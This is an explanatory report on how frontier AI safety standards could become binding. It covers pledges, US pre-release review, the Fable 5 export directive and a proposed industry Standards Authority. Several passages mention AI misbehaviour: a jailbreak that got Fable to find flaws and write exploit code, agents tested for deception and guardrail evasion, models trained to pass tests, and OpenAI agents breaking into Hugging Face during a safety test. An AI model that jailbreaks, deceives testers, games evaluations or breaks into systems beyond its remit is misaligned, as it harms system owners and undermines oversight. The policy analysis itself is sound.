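# Binding Standards and Independent Governance Bodies for Frontier AI, and How They Would Be Enforced

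## What makes an industry standard binding

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The group includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as well as Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The term has no common legal definition, and each law sets its own threshold, usually based on the computing power used to train a model or the size of the firm.

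The safety standards under discussion for these firms mostly address severe risks, meaning harms that could reach large numbers of people who never used the product. These usually include help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and nobody can stop it. The cyber risk is already concrete. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, in virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for as little as $50 a run.

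A standard is a written requirement for how a firm builds, tests, runs or reports on something, specific enough for someone to check. It is binding when a breach brings a penalty that the firm cannot escape by withdrawing. Most AI safety standards so far are not binding. Many are set out in safety frameworks, the documents developers publish to explain which severe risks they test for and what they do about them.

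### Four jobs and six routes

Any scheme for holding firms to a standard involves four tasks: writing the rules, checking whether firms follow them, punishing breaches, and supplying the power behind the punishment. Restaurant hygiene shows how the last two differ. A food agency writes the rules, an inspector checks the kitchen, and the town council can withdraw the restaurant's licence if the kitchen is dirty. Losing the licence is a punishment only because a separate law makes it an offence to serve meals without one.

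Private and public bodies can divide these jobs in many ways. A self-regulatory organisation is a private body, usually funded by an industry, that writes rules for its members, checks compliance and punishes breaches. A backstop regulator is a government agency that approves, reviews or can replace what the private body does. One reason to have a backstop is capture, which happens when a rule-making body serves the firms it is meant to oversee. Under the voluntary AI pledges there is hardly anything to capture, because the developers do most of the work themselves and nobody has the job of punishing breaches. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes labs that define what safety means, evaluate themselves against their own definition, interpret the results and revise the commitments unilaterally.

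Standards come to bind by several routes, which differ mainly in where the power comes from.

The simplest way to make an industry standard binding is through a membership contract. A tennis club can suspend a player who breaks its rules, but the player can join another club. Such a contract binds members only when they need to be in the organization.

A statute can delegate authority to a private body so that members cannot escape its rules by leaving. In many countries, the law allows only people on the professional body's register to practise as lawyers, so a lawyer whom the body strikes off may not practise anywhere in the jurisdiction. American stockbrokers are subject to a similar arrangement with FINRA, their industry's own regulator.

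Incorporation by reference makes a privately written standard compulsory by citing it in a law or regulation. This gives legal force to the document rather than to the organisation that wrote it. For example, when a town by-law requires every new staircase to follow a published building code, the code has the force of law for new staircases in that town.

Presumption of conformity is looser. A toy maker that follows the EU's official toy standard is presumed to comply with toy-safety law unless an inspector shows otherwise, but it may instead use another design and prove its safety some other way. The EU's approach to AI is somewhat similar, since developers can sign a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

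A law can also make a firm keep its own published rules, much as a consumer agency can fine a shop for breaking its promise of refunds within thirty days. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The weakness of this approach is that the firm still writes the rules and can change them.

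Finally, insurers, large buyers or whoever controls access to a market can make a standard binding through indirect pressure. A landlord who wants fire insurance, for example, fits smoke alarms because the insurer requires them, even where the law doesn't. Control of market access is the bluntest form of this pressure, and it has already been used on frontier AI. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export-control directive to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release.

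### Why promises weaken in a race

Voluntary standards suffer from a free-rider problem. Every firm gains if all are careful, but each gains more if only the others are. Suppose two developers, A and B, are each about to release a model. Full safety testing costs money and delays the release by some months. The table gives each firm's profit in millions of dollars, using invented numbers.

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
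|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | A 100, B 100 | A 40, B 130 |
| A cuts testing | A 130, B 40 | A 60, B 60 |

If B tests, A earns 130 by cutting and 100 by testing. If B cuts, A earns 60 by cutting and 40 by testing. A therefore earns more by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both cut and earn 60 each, although they would have earned 100 each if both had tested. A joint promise to test does not change these payoffs.

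A penalty makes an industry standard binding when firms expect to lose more from a breach than they gain. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that somebody detects the breach and imposes the penalty. A firm gains $30 million by cutting testing when its rival tests and $20 million when its rival also cuts, so the expected penalty must exceed $30 million to make testing the better choice in both cases. If checkers catch every breach, a fine of just over $30 million is enough. If they catch half, the fine must exceed $60 million, and if they catch one in ten, $300 million. With an expected penalty of $25 million, a firm still does better by cutting when its rival tests ($105 million against $100 million), but does better by testing when its rival cuts ($40 million against $35 million). The stable result is that one firm tests and earns $40 million while the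 other cuts and earns $105 million.

On these figures, California's $1 million fine would be far too small to deter violations, even if detection were certain, unless the state could prove more than thirty violations at once. Suspending a model from sale could easily cost a developer enough to do so.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does the same calculation for data-protection fines in India and includes reputational damage in the penalty. A firm saves 100 million rupees a year by not complying, but risks a fine of 2.5 billion and reputational damage of 1 billion. At a 15% joint chance of a breach and a sanction, the expected penalty is 525 million, and complying is cheaper at any chance above about 3%. The paper concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine, which follows when fines are already large relative to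 the cost of complying. The conclusion applies only partly to frontier AI, because much of what a firm loses by complying in a race is its lead. That loss depends on its rivals' conduct and grows with the value of being first.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a development race in pairs. In each round, players could move one step by developing safely, or one and a half steps, with a higher immediate payoff, by developing unsafely. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback on winning or tying, up to a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players were no more careful under the 90% ceiling than under the 60% one. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round, and players who had fallen behind tended to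 take more risks. The result is suggestive at most, because the researchers looked for these patterns only after their preregistered predictions had failed, and the players were not company boards. But it fits the idea that a firm will care a good deal about whether the rules also bind its competitor.

Developers now say much the same about themselves. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. An executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead," according to a TIME report quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In its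 own post on the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests could not establish whether a model had really crossed a danger threshold, that Washington had turned against regulation, and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. Competition was therefore only one of the reasons, and a fine would not have resolved the uncertainty about the tests.

In the same post, however, Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build filters against biological and chemical weapons misuse, which it activated in May 2025. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy. Anthropic had hoped for a "race to the top", in which firms compete to look careful. If customers, staff and governments reward care enough, the 130 in the table falls below 100 and the problem goes away. This seems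 to have been the case while the safeguards were a fairly light burden.

### How companies kept the pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists them, and they include testing by inside and outside experts, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do. Commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July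 2024. On the day of the first announcement, an Associated Press report, carried by PBS as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that the pledges did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken verbatim from the text. They scored all sixteen companies on what the companies had themselves made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

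The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%); Apple came last with 13%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where eleven received zero. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another; its company scores fit the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps market the models.

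These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A zero means that the researchers found insufficient public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Other choices in the method favoured the companies. Firms that make no audio or image models automatically passed the watermarking commitment, and contradictory behaviour elsewhere did not lower any company's score. The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without a pledge. Wang and colleagues mainly blame the design of the commitments, because the White House set up no mechanism to monitor them or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out.

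The six top scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes technical guidance, but its members are also among the largest developers and most of them signed first. The Forum is not a self-regulatory organisation. Its most concrete product is a voluntary information-sharing agreement from March 2025, which every member has signed. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that firms have since shared ways of bypassing model safeguards, details of threats and findings about dangerous capabilities. The update mentions no penalty for members that withhold information.

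The next round of promises, made by sixteen organisations at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further on paper. The organisations agreed to publish safety frameworks before the following summit, in France in early 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) commits each one to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below them. But each organisation sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has met them.

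Many missed even the deadline for publishing a framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found in February 2025 that most of the original sixteen signatories had not met every part of the promise. By that November there were twenty signatories, and eight of them, including all three from China, had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

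Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks that companies did publish on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The criteria are demanding for a young field, but a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54%, so ignorance of what to do does not fully explain the low scores. The frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for the most important decisions, including pausing development.

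Developers then loosened their frameworks further when they revised them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve successive pairs of framework versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of the material changes, readers could not have learned from the developer's own account of the revision what had changed and in which direction. The share falls to 30% if vague mentions count as disclosure. These figures call for some caution because a language model did the first round of coding, no second person coded independently, and the rules counted a commitment that had become both stricter and looser as weakened. Even so, the finding is a problem for any law that, like California's, requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

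In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally near a danger line. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, but Anthropic's own post also describes the change to its pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, provided that well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under verifiable terms. Neither offered to pause first, which is what the payoff table would predict.

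Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU now require frontier developers to write safety frameworks, and both Anthropic and GovAI trace those requirements partly to earlier voluntary frameworks. In Washington, the White House called the 2023 commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation took over. But the next step there was another set of promises, an accord that six companies signed in September 2026. Duball's report on it is headlined *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

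## US federal review of models before release

Three months before the September accord, President Trump signed an order setting up another voluntary scheme, in which developers let federal agencies examine new models before release. No law punishes developers that don't take part. But ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its separate power over exports to force two Anthropic models off the market, and every developer now has to take that power into account.

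### The executive order of June 2026

The scheme grew out of worry about one model, Anthropic's Mythos. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, traces it to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to do two things.

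One was to build a classified set of tests for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Only cyber ability matters, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

The other task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model is covered, give officials access for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early. The 30 days end when those partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

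The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share responsibility for both tasks, in consultation with White House offices and the Commerce Department. The order does not specify what happens if a model does badly in the tests. It states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing an AI model. Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement through this order anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would support it.

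### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had all helped to attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so Anthropic had already done much of what the order invites developers to do.

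Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

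The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company refused. A senior official quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called export controls "a last resort". Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws minor. It added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including several older and weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the claim is specific and others could check it. The government offered less evidence that others could check. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, told a House hearing in July that the decision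 rested on an evaluation of the risks.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

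By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company had also promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint testing. The order could not have compelled any of this. Nineteen days without its best models evidently made the company more forthcoming, although it had already worked with government testers for nearly two years.

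### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While the Anthropic models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed and began a restricted preview on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company objected to this kind of process as a long-term default but called it the strongest path to a wider release within weeks.

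Government testers then examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer their questions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to go ahead. A White House official disputed this: "No such permission is required or granted." The official was legally correct, because the Commerce Department had not sent OpenAI an export-control letter. But OpenAI had held back its main product for 13 days because officials asked it to.

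### How export law can cover an online model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It normally does so through published rules, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never sent one as broad as the Anthropic directive.

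Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If an engineer from India reads a controlled blueprint in Ohio, the law treats the blueprint as sent to India. Lutnick's letter could therefore apply to Anthropic's own staff in California.

It is much less clear that typing a question into a chatbot counts as an export. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might try to control. The model's weights are the easiest to treat as an export, but they stay on the company's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees and hardly any customers. Some of the model's answers might qualify if they contained information needed to build controlled hacking tools. The case is weakest for access to the running model itself, which is what the June letter restricted.

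The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and companies still rely on that advice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have the power to control it.

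One counter-argument is that giving access to a model amounts to giving away the technology, because rivals can copy the model's abilities by training their own system on its answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule exempts the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though skilled engineers can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

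Lutnick relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave him some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but the firm knows of no precedent for using those grounds against every foreign person. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the directive, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

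The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties for not complying, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic thought the order was mistaken but complied within hours. A company can be forced to comply even when the legal power behind an order is doubtful, if defying it risks prosecution and a court would need months to rule, by which time the product may be out of date.

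### The testers at CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it models for testing before release since 2024, and many other leading developers later agreed to do the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Because these agreements are voluntary, CAISI cannot use them to demand a model from an unwilling developer or to block a release. Doing either depends on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), another Commerce Department agency. Several proposals would enlarge CAISI or create a new body alongside it.

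The executive order does not name CAISI, and it has the NSA decide which models are covered. In practice, CAISI tested GPT-5.6 and examined Fable's safeguards before and after the repair. When members of Congress asked who had assessed the risk from Fable, Kessler also pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if officials thought that even a small leak from such a capable model was too much. There is no published criterion that would settle this.

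### Whether this is licensing

Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. He made the argument at length in August for the Center for American Progress. He wrote that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps mean the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public may have it. He thinks no developer can treat a White House request as optional after what happened to Anthropic.

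The best evidence that the June order's voluntary scheme is at least partly binding comes from Kessler, the official who runs export controls. A congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, and Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the path in the order. That is a threat to punish companies that leave the scheme.

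Still, a licensed company knows what it had to prove, and the authority usually needs a stated reason to revoke the licence. Under the present arrangement, developers can release a model without asking the government, but they get no assurance that it can stay on the market, even if they ask. Fable 5, for example, went through government testing and was off the market three days after launch. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* calls the two June interventions "improvised regulation", which is probably the more accurate description.

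An ad hoc process leaves room for favouritism. Kessler confirmed that his bureau had not put the letter through the review by other departments that ordinary licence applications receive, and said that none was required. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the theory that officials were simply pursuing Anthropic, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request. Conner himself allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Anthropic wants a statute that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process.

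### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework around the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the big companies had read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 28 organisations asked the president on 9 September to release the text. The signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that national security might justify withholding some parts, but argued that the standards and the procedure should be public. They warned that rules known only to the largest developers could entrench those firms and invite regulatory capture.

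Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had meanwhile sued under the Freedom of Information Act. Marcus (2026) noted in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the first 132 pages, released in September, revealed very little. On 30 October the White House's cyber office withheld another 30 records in full, including a seven-page text called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the office did so despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

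The office cited three exemptions, which cover classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and privileged communications within government. The first seems partly justified, because if the NSA published its tests, developers could train models to pass them, and foreign intelligence services would learn which attacks it considers dangerous. The exemption for internal communications mainly protects the advice officials give each other before a decision, so it fits the draft executive order, which the office also withheld, better than a finished framework, particularly if companies have already seen it.

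The White House has withheld both its framework and the tests, although it could publish the framework and keep only the tests secret. The framework may still guide the few large developers that have read it, and government testers can apply it to their models. But small developers cannot prepare for it, and independent auditors cannot check models against it. Congress also has to legislate on frontier AI without knowing what the executive branch already asks for.

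Anthropic's case shows that the lack of a public rule can hurt even a well-connected firm. As the company observed afterwards, developers and governments have no agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak must be before somebody acts. It is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first criterion. With a public scale, outsiders could have judged whether the withdrawal was justified.

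Secrecy also makes the penalty a poor deterrent against cutting corners in a race, because a developer can only guess how likely punishment is and whether its rivals face the same rule. But it knows that officials can take its product off the market overnight, so good relations with the Commerce Department may seem more useful than further testing.

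## The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

About two weeks after Fable 5 returned to the market, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a permanent body to replace this kind of improvisation. It would test frontier models before release, with industry funding and federal oversight. The administration considered a similar plan but let it stall. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now preparing a private version, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could write much the same standards as a federally overseen body but would have far less power to enforce them.

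### The Hassabis framework

In his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis modelled his proposed body on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The new body would choose benchmarks, which are tests that score what a model can do, and set thresholds on them. A model that reaches the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class" and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". Benchmarks can catch a very capable model that cost little to train, which a threshold based on computing power would miss. But a developer cannot be sure whether the rules apply until it has run the tests.

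At first, developers would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. The body would test for hacking ability, biological threats and other severe risks, and would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on national security. It could also test AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, for signs of deception and attempts to get round safety guardrails. Once this procedure had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass it before being offered in the US market. Hassabis does not specify who would decide that the procedure was good enough, or what law would make it compulsory.

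The tests would change often, perhaps every quarter at first, because models improve until nearly all of them get top marks and a test no longer distinguishes between them. Developers would help write the early tests. Later the body would write its own "held-out" tests and keep them from developers, who could otherwise train a model on the questions so that it scored well without having the ability being tested.

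Industry would provide most of the money, since large-scale testing needs expensive computing power and researchers whom the companies also want to hire. The essay proposes a board that includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis went further, saying that independent members should hold the majority, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

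Only the release test would become compulsory. Hassabis would encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, protect their systems, vet key staff and pay for enough safety research, but he proposes no penalty for labs that don't. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if the danger became serious enough.

### Who could stop a release

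OpenAI had published a different plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June, the same week as Trump's executive order. The company asked policymakers to make CAISI a permanent institution with its own legal powers. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to be evaluated by it before public release. But CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response.

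The law would also set CAISI a deadline. If CAISI missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. This would protect companies from delays by the agency, but it would also let Congress weaken the requirement by underfunding CAISI. If the agency had enough staff to examine two models a month and developers submitted four, two could be released without a finished evaluation.

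In other respects the blueprint goes further than the Hassabis framework, under which testing begins only when a developer wants to release a model. OpenAI proposes that independent assessors certified by CAISI periodically examine frontier developers. They would assess powerful models that a company uses only internally, as well as progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. A separate auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework. Developers that broke their transparency, reporting and safety duties would face "enforceable consequences", which the blueprint does not define. Federal agencies could not use frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised evaluation.

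Shortly after the June order, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared frontier models to aeroplanes and proposed a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. He wrote that a model that failed to meet high safety standards should have its release "blocked or reversed", so the agency could also withdraw a model already on sale. According to Coin Insider, the rules would apply above a threshold of computing power, and outside auditors would examine cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

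| Design | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, voluntary phase | The standards body, with federal agencies | The developer |
| Hassabis, compulsory phase | The standards body, with federal agencies | The standards body, by refusing a pass |
| OpenAI | CAISI, plus assessors it certifies | The developer |
| Amodei | Outside auditors | A federal agency, from the start |

The three company heads agree that outsiders should test models before release, and Axios presented them as converging on similar rules. But OpenAI's blueprint and Amodei's proposal take opposite positions on who may stop a release. Sam Altman has also suggested a US-led international forum, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify companies and countries and use access to models and markets as leverage.

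The main argument for OpenAI's position is that a new agency with unreliable tests will make mistakes, and a mistaken veto could keep a useful model off the market. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, made a related objection to Amodei's plan, calling it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted queues of models waiting for approval while China carried on without such limits (Fortune, 2026). The compulsory phase of Hassabis's framework could also cause queues, although he suggests a review of at most 30 days during the voluntary phase.

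One objection to OpenAI's position is that a developer could learn from CAISI that its model was dangerous, publish the finding and release the model anyway. Publicity and the threat of lawsuits would discourage that, but they may not be enough in a close race. Another objection is that the government would keep a veto even if CAISI had no enforcement power, because OpenAI's plan would not remove the export-control power that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic.

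### From a federal plan to a private body

For a few weeks the administration seemed likely to adopt something close to the Hassabis framework. Hassabis told Axios that officials' response had been "very positive" and that he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year. Three days after his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, for the Council on Foreign Relations. The Treasury's version would report to a Treasury official, according to Gadinis (2026) in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*.

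Officials drafted an executive order, but it failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Li Jia's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. Stan and Li do not confirm each other, because both rely on The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which cites unnamed people familiar with the plan. Their explanations are compatible, since opposition from two of the industry's most powerful executives could easily have driven away the draft's supporters.

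Meanwhile, pressure on the companies grew. Li reports that during a safety test, a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-source models and code. Two researchers who had left Anthropic and Google DeepMind publicly warned of catastrophe, and on 12 September Amodei called for slower development. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. President Trump dismissed the warnings as "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gadinis quotes a post in which the president wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

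OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on the Hassabis proposal. Nine days later, The Information reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

Under the plan, the Authority would write safety and security standards for frontier models and set the benchmarks that determine which models the standards cover. It would also support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify auditors. Li adds that it would specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary safety promises. That could be useful because many of those promises rely on vague phrases such as "as appropriate".

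The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex testing and wanted to supplement its work, but nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the testing. Possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, until recently an AI adviser in the Trump White House, Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

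Stan noted that the reports did not define the Authority's enforcement powers. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* described the standards as voluntary. If so, the Authority would write the rules and auditors and testers would check compliance, but nobody would be responsible for punishing breaches.

The Authority could still punish members through a contract, for example with fines, public censure or expulsion. But a member can always leave, so no penalty can cost it more than membership is worth. In the earlier example of two competing developers, membership would have to be worth more than $30 million to each. It could conceivably be worth that much if large customers, insurers or governments insist on certified developers, but probably not if it brings only some prestige.

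By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Authority had begun work. News reports since September concerned the companies' wish for an antitrust exemption, which would affect what such a body is allowed to do.

### Five questions from the Council on Foreign Relations

Nguyen and colleagues, who had been senior technology officials or policy specialists, broadly welcomed the FINRA model when they assessed it in July. They considered five design problems harder than the choice of institution: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. They had in mind a body with federal oversight, and most of the five problems get harder without it.

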